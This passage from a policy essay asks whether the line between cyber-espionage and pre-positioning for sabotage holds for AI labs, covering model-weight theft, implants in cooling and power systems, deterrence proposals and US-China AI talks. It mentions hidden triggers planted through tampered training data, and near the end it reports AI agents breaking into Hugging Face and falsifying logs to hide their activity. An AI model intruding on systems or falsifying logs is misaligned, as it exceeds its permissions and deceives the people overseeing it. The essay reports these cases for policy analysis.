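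0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, or about 25 percent.

These estimates are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give a result of 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would give 39 percent. The result also covers every form of sabotage up to nuclear strikes, so the chance that hidden network access alone would be enough is lower.

Other researchers give deterrence by sabotage a smaller role or none. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's basic threat is credible and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,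 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States deter attacks by making its AI industry better able to withstand them.

Resilience measures such as spare electrical transformers and protected checkpoints would make a hidden foothold in a data center less useful, even if nobody ever found it. They would not help against a trigger that was already in the model when the checkpoint was saved, because restoring the checkpoint would restore the trigger too.

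## Whether the same line would hold for AI

The case for applying the Typhoon distinction to AI rests on five premises:

1. Secretly copying information leaves the victim's systems working.
2. An intruder who keeps access can do harm later.
3. Whoever finds the intruder can tell which of the two is going on.
4. Rival states both gain from tolerating espionage.
5. Copying model weights is espionage, and an implant in a lab or data center is pre-positioning.

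If all five premises hold, the United States should respond to stolen weights with counterintelligence and better defenses, as Lonergan and Poznansky would respond to Salt Typhoon. It should reserve threats for hidden access like Volt Typhoon's. Each premise is partly true of AI, but it would be much harder to tell spying from preparation for sabotage inside an AI lab than inside a water utility.

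### Harm from a copy and harm from a foothold

The first premise holds for model weights, since the developer can still run its model after a theft and loses only exclusive control of it. Lohn thinks stealing AI technology would help China by strengthening its own industry and by weakening American companies' markets and influence. That damage is real, but a successful competitor could cause it lawfully.

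An intruder who keeps access to a system threatens later damage only if they can change something. A spy could read a lab's internal messages for five years, which is how long some of Volt Typhoon's footholds lasted, without ever being able to damage a model.

Stolen model weights can also remain dangerous for longer than a foothold in a utility's network. The utility can end the threat from a break-in by removing every hacker and closing the way in, but an AI developer that does the same leaves the thief with a copy of the weights.

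### A victim with something to steal

Officials interpreted Volt Typhoon as preparation for sabotage partly because a small water utility holds little that a spy would want. An AI lab holds model weights, research methods and plans, so almost any foothold there can be explained as spying.

Other clues that distinguish sabotage from espionage would also be less useful at an AI lab. Movement toward the control systems was a warning sign at the water utility, but the computers that train a lab's model also hold its weights, so a thief and a saboteur would head for the same machines. Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly came back to refresh their stolen passwords, but a thief waiting for a lab's next model might do the same for months.

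Suppose again that one such intrusion is preparation for sabotage for every four that are spying, and that hackers preparing sabotage are half as likely as spies to choose a lab. The odds that an intrusion at a lab is preparation for sabotage then fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or from 20 percent to about 11 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the choice of a lab is evidence against sabotage, whereas the choice of the water utility was evidence for it.

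This problem may spread beyond AI companies. Lohn points out that a thief who has the design of an advanced chipmaking machine still lacks the experience of the engineers who keep it running. Companies are now writing down that kind of knowledge so that AI systems can use it, which also makes it easier to steal. If a water utility did the same, it would have more information that a spy might want, so an intrusion there would be weaker evidence of preparation for sabotage than it was in 2023.

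A data center's power and cooling systems are a better test, because they contain much less worth stealing. A cooling controller holds temperatures, pump speeds and alarm settings. A spy could use these to work out how busy the site is and perhaps when a large training run began, but couldn't get the model from them.

Access to the building's electrical controls could reveal more. It would probably tell a spy when training was happening, but little about the model itself. Arnold quotes Gladstone AI's description of an attack that reconstructs the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. Other attacks use electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration. But a building's electricity meter combines the consumption of thousands of chips, and a frontier model is much more complex than a small one.

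Hackers might also enter the cooling network only to reach the servers, so a defender who finds them there should check where they went next and what their software can do. Software that records temperatures could be for spying, but software that can stop the pumps and silence the alarm is hard to explain except as preparation for sabotage.

### Who gains from tolerating theft

Lonergan and Poznansky describe a custom of tolerating foreign spying for national security, and they contrast Salt Typhoon with China's earlier theft of intellectual property. Model weights have both national security and commercial value, so the custom only partly covers stealing them.

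If both countries agreed to tolerate the theft of weights, the gains would also be uneven. American companies have the most capable models, so China would gain more and the United States would give up more. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have taken the lead among open models, whose weights anyone can download, so American spies don't need to steal those. They would still want China's unreleased models and its government's plans.

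Tolerating surveillance of a rival's progress is easier to defend, because a government that can see its rival is years from a decisive advance has less reason to panic. This would justify tolerating a spy who reads progress reports, but not one who copies the finished model.

### Six intrusions

Suppose Chinese state hackers copy one model's weights from an American developer and leave. The developer might notice nothing, or it might find a large transfer in its logs weeks later. If it found the transfer, it would change passwords, check for other missing files and call the FBI. Washington could sanction a company linked to the hackers, as it did over Salt Typhoon, or disrupt the hackers' own systems, an approach the Pentagon calls "defend forward." Neither response would get the weights back. Lonergan and Poznansky also caution that a country that answers espionage with offensive hacking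 should expect the same in return.

If the hackers keep their access after copying the weights, the developer would see an outsider occasionally signing in with a stolen password and taking nothing. At a water utility, this would look like preparation for sabotage, as in Volt Typhoon, but at a lab the most likely explanation is that the hackers are waiting to steal the next model. The developer would remove them, and if the password belonged to an administrator, it might also pause training to check whether anyone had changed the data or code. Discovering a spy who was only waiting could therefore lead to an expensive interruption.

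A spy could also enter the lab just to follow its progress. Investigators would find an account that had opened test results, schedules and messages but had no permission to change them. This is the mildest of the six cases, and the lab would probably just close the account. But what the spy learned about the lab's main project could help a saboteur, and a government that already feared an attack might respond by moving the project or tightening security around the data center.

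An intruder with write access to the training pipeline can alter the data or code used to train a model. Investigators might find that an intruder had this access but see no sign that the intruder had used it. They could compare the files with clean copies and go back to an earlier checkpoint, but they couldn't rule out a hidden trigger. The lab would have to assume tampering, although the intruder may have wanted administrator rights only to get past controls on copying. The lab could lose weeks of work even if the intruder never changed a file. In this case, the most cautious response goes furthest beyond what espionage alone would require.

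An implant in the data center's cooling system would show up as unfamiliar software or a changed setting in a controller. The operator could isolate the controller, run the pumps by hand if the equipment allowed it, and shut the machines down if it didn't. Officials would probably compare the discovery to Volt Typhoon and treat it as a threat, but they would first have to rule out a criminal planning to demand a ransom, or a remote maintenance function that the manufacturer had built in. The second possibility matters because Chinese-made parts in American data centers could provide hidden access, as Arnold reports from Gladstone's study. Investigators would have no break-in to examine if the access came with the part.

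In the last case, the implant is at the utility that supplies the data center. The utility would see it, but the AI developer might never hear of it. US agencies would have good reason to call this pre-positioning, since they have already interpreted similar intrusions that way. But they would struggle to show that AI was the target, because the same substation might also serve a hospital, a naval base and thousands of homes. If nearly all the substation's power went to the data center, the case that AI was the target would be much stronger.

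Hackers can use an implant to spy as well as to prepare for sabotage. Salt Typhoon's hackers modified routers so they could keep spying, and someone could plant software in an AI lab for the same reason. The changes the software can make are therefore better evidence of its purpose than its presence is.

### When stolen weights are themselves a capability

One objection to treating weight theft as espionage is that the thief gets a usable tool as well as information. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. If a future model could do that, copying its weights would be closer to stealing a weapon than to stealing phone records. The thief would need only enough chips and some engineering to run the model, whereas someone who copied a missile's blueprints would still have to build the missile.

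Models that find software flaws already pose a smaller version of this problem. Lohn explains that software makers can often write a fix quickly, but some systems are hard to shut down for an update, and a faulty update can crash them. While customers wait to install the fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Someone who stole a strong model could use it to find flaws faster than utilities and hospitals could patch them.

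US officials also treat the American lead in AI as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report of November 20, 2026, in The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On his view, stealing an American model makes the United States less safe even if the thief never attacks anyone with it.

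This objection shows that some weight thefts could be more dangerous than some footholds, but it doesn't make the theft an attack. The thief still has to decide to use the model against someone, and the United States could respond to that decision separately. A government can call a theft espionage and still punish it heavily, much as countries give long prison sentences to spies who steal weapons secrets. But Lonergan and Poznansky's advice to rely on defense is less persuasive for weights than for phone records, because the theft may harm the victim for years.

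### When a shrinking or growing lead rewards early sabotage

Another objection is that the fear behind MAIM, that a rival will soon be too powerful to stop, is a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues give two nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the examples show only that frightened people consider such steps.

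In both examples, the side that was ahead thought about attacking the side that was catching up. This suggests that if China stole a leading American AI model and narrowed the American lead, Washington might be tempted to sabotage the Chinese data centers running the copy. China, by contrast, would want to slow the United States if the American lead were growing, and a stolen model could make doing so less urgent.

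This weakens the comparison with Volt Typhoon. Lonergan and Poznansky advised responding to Volt Typhoon by concentrating on preventing war. But a country that wanted to stop a rival's AI project might have to act in peacetime, before a particular model finished training. If it had a foothold in a lab's training system, it could be tempted to use it within weeks, and an American promise to defend Taiwan would not discourage that.

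China doesn't currently behave like a country that expects the next American model to decide its fate. Its interest in American models is mixed, and Bessent said in November 2026 that it was ordering few of the American chips it could buy. A government with that expectation would probably order more of them. A sudden American advance could change China's priorities.

### Four ways to draw the line

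A government could define the forbidden conduct by the intruder's purpose, the target, write access or the effect. Each definition would forbid a different set of the six intrusions.

| Intrusion | **Purpose:** no access kept for sabotage | **Target:** no access to power, cooling or utilities | **Write access:** no power to change training or control systems | **Effect:** no disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
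| One copy of the weights | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the thief could only read | Allowed |
| Foothold kept after copying | Depends on intent | Allowed | Depends on the intruder's permissions | Allowed |
| Read-only monitoring | Allowed unless it serves to choose targets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write access to training | Depends on intent | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed until the intruder changes something |
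| Implant in data center cooling | Forbidden if meant for sabotage | Forbidden | Forbidden if it can change settings | Allowed until it interrupts cooling |
| Implant at the utility | Forbidden if meant for sabotage | Forbidden | Forbidden if it can change settings | Allowed until it interrupts supply |

People care most about an intrusion's purpose, which is also the hardest thing to establish. A rule based on purpose would work for an implant in a cooling system, since it would have few innocent explanations, but would fail for a foothold in a lab, because the intruder could always claim to be spying.

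A rule based on effect is the easiest to apply and fits how governments usually interpret the ban on force. But it comes too late, because the developer would have to wait for a ruined training run or an overheated data center before it could say anyone had broken the rule.

A rule based on the target resembles Vish's proposal to forbid access to systems with no espionage value. Investigators can usually tell which system a hacker entered, even if not why. Such a rule would protect power, cooling and water, but not the training pipeline, where a saboteur could do subtler damage.

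Write access would cover that gap. Many systems log who may change a file and who has done so, which gives investigators something more definite than intent. But again, a stolen administrator password allows both reading and writing. A lab could make the rule easier to apply by allowing only separate accounts to change training data. An intruder found in a read-only account would then look like a spy, unless they had also taken over one of the accounts with write access.

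Rules on which systems may be targeted and rules on write access would work best together. They would cover the training pipeline, the cooling system and the utility while still allowing ordinary spying. Neither would stop the theft of model weights, which a government would have to discourage in some other way. Both would be hard to enforce against a state that denied the intrusion, because the main evidence would be the victim's logs, and publishing them could show the hackers how they were detected.

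### The proposal for an AI deterrence strategy

A line between theft and sabotage can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. In July 2026, a group of security experts ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of 68 possible projects in AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Most of the lead researchers work at RAND or at Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems.

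The researchers sent 30 interview invitations, conducted five interviews and drew up a list of about 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added projects to the list and rated each one's importance from one to five. The researchers converted ratings of three, four and five to 1, 10 and 100, then averaged the scores for each project. The deterrence strategy scored highest, at 46.89, followed by sharing threat intelligence with AI labs, at 46.75.

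That lead is too small to mean much. Participants could skip projects, and only one set of whole-number ratings for each of the top two fits the published averages and spreads. Nine people rated the deterrence strategy, and four gave it a five. Twelve rated intelligence sharing, and five gave it a five, six a four and one a three. On the original scale, deterrence averages 4.0 and intelligence sharing about 4.3, so deterrence came first only because the conversion gives top marks so much weight. If one of the deterrence strategy's fives had been a four, its score would have dropped by 10 points. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the steep scale make the results sensitive to individual ratings.

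Deterrence was also not among the ten most cost-effective projects. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one, using effort scores from seven other experts. Deterrence scored 0.18, compared with 2.29 for an online library of security resources, which workshop participants had rated far less important.

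Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI labs and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had shaped the recommendations. The conflict is most direct for the proposals on testing and auditing, which could bring Irregular customers. A deterrence strategy would benefit the company less directly, by making AI security a higher government priority.

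The agenda's second chapter proposes a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a short public statement for rivals. Possible responses to weight theft or an attack on AI infrastructure include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The chapter treats theft and sabotage as parts of one problem, but suggests that researchers work out what level of response would suit each, and do the same for attacks through suppliers and coercion of AI employees. It advises against publishing a fixed list of acts and penalties, because officials need room to respond to unforeseen cases.

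Gekker and colleagues also recognize that a public warning could backfire. By naming the AI assets it most wants to protect, the United States might tell rivals which ones are valuable and poorly defended.

If Lonergan and Poznansky are right that threats rarely deter espionage, a strategy that promises to punish weight theft may fail often, and each failure would make the threats against sabotage less believable. A public commitment limited to sabotage would avoid that, but China might conclude that theft would bring little punishment. Keeping the penalties for theft in the classified part of the strategy might be the best compromise, although a penalty can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

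According to Gekker and colleagues, the United States had not stated how it would respond to the theft of AI assets or sabotage of AI infrastructure, and no office was responsible for working that out. The government had described what it wants to protect. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation.

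### The US-China dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue at their September 2026 summit in Washington. Early reports suggested it might deal with hacking. Asia Times (2026) expected the two governments to discuss powerful models that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Chen, writing for Reuters on September 4, reported that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI.

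The announcements were vaguer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key passages from both governments, which are nearly identical except that the US uses the term "super intelligence." Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions stolen models or sabotaged data centers.

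Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has since named several topics, including AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On November 10 he added methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Bessent does not mention theft or sabotage of AI systems in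 any of these accounts.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the talks to go further and has proposed that the two governments define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. China denies Volt Typhoon and would have little reason to negotiate over a kind of hacking it says it doesn't do. On the US side, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine agencies and offices with some role in governing frontier AI, none of them clearly in charge of reducing risks with China.

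The incident channel could still help if the intruder in a lab were an AI agent that no government sent, a situation the Typhoon comparison leaves out. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If Chinese-built agents did that to an American lab, investigators could easily mistake it for a state operation. A prompt warning from Beijing might prevent that, if Washington believed it.

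Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. As of November 17, public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
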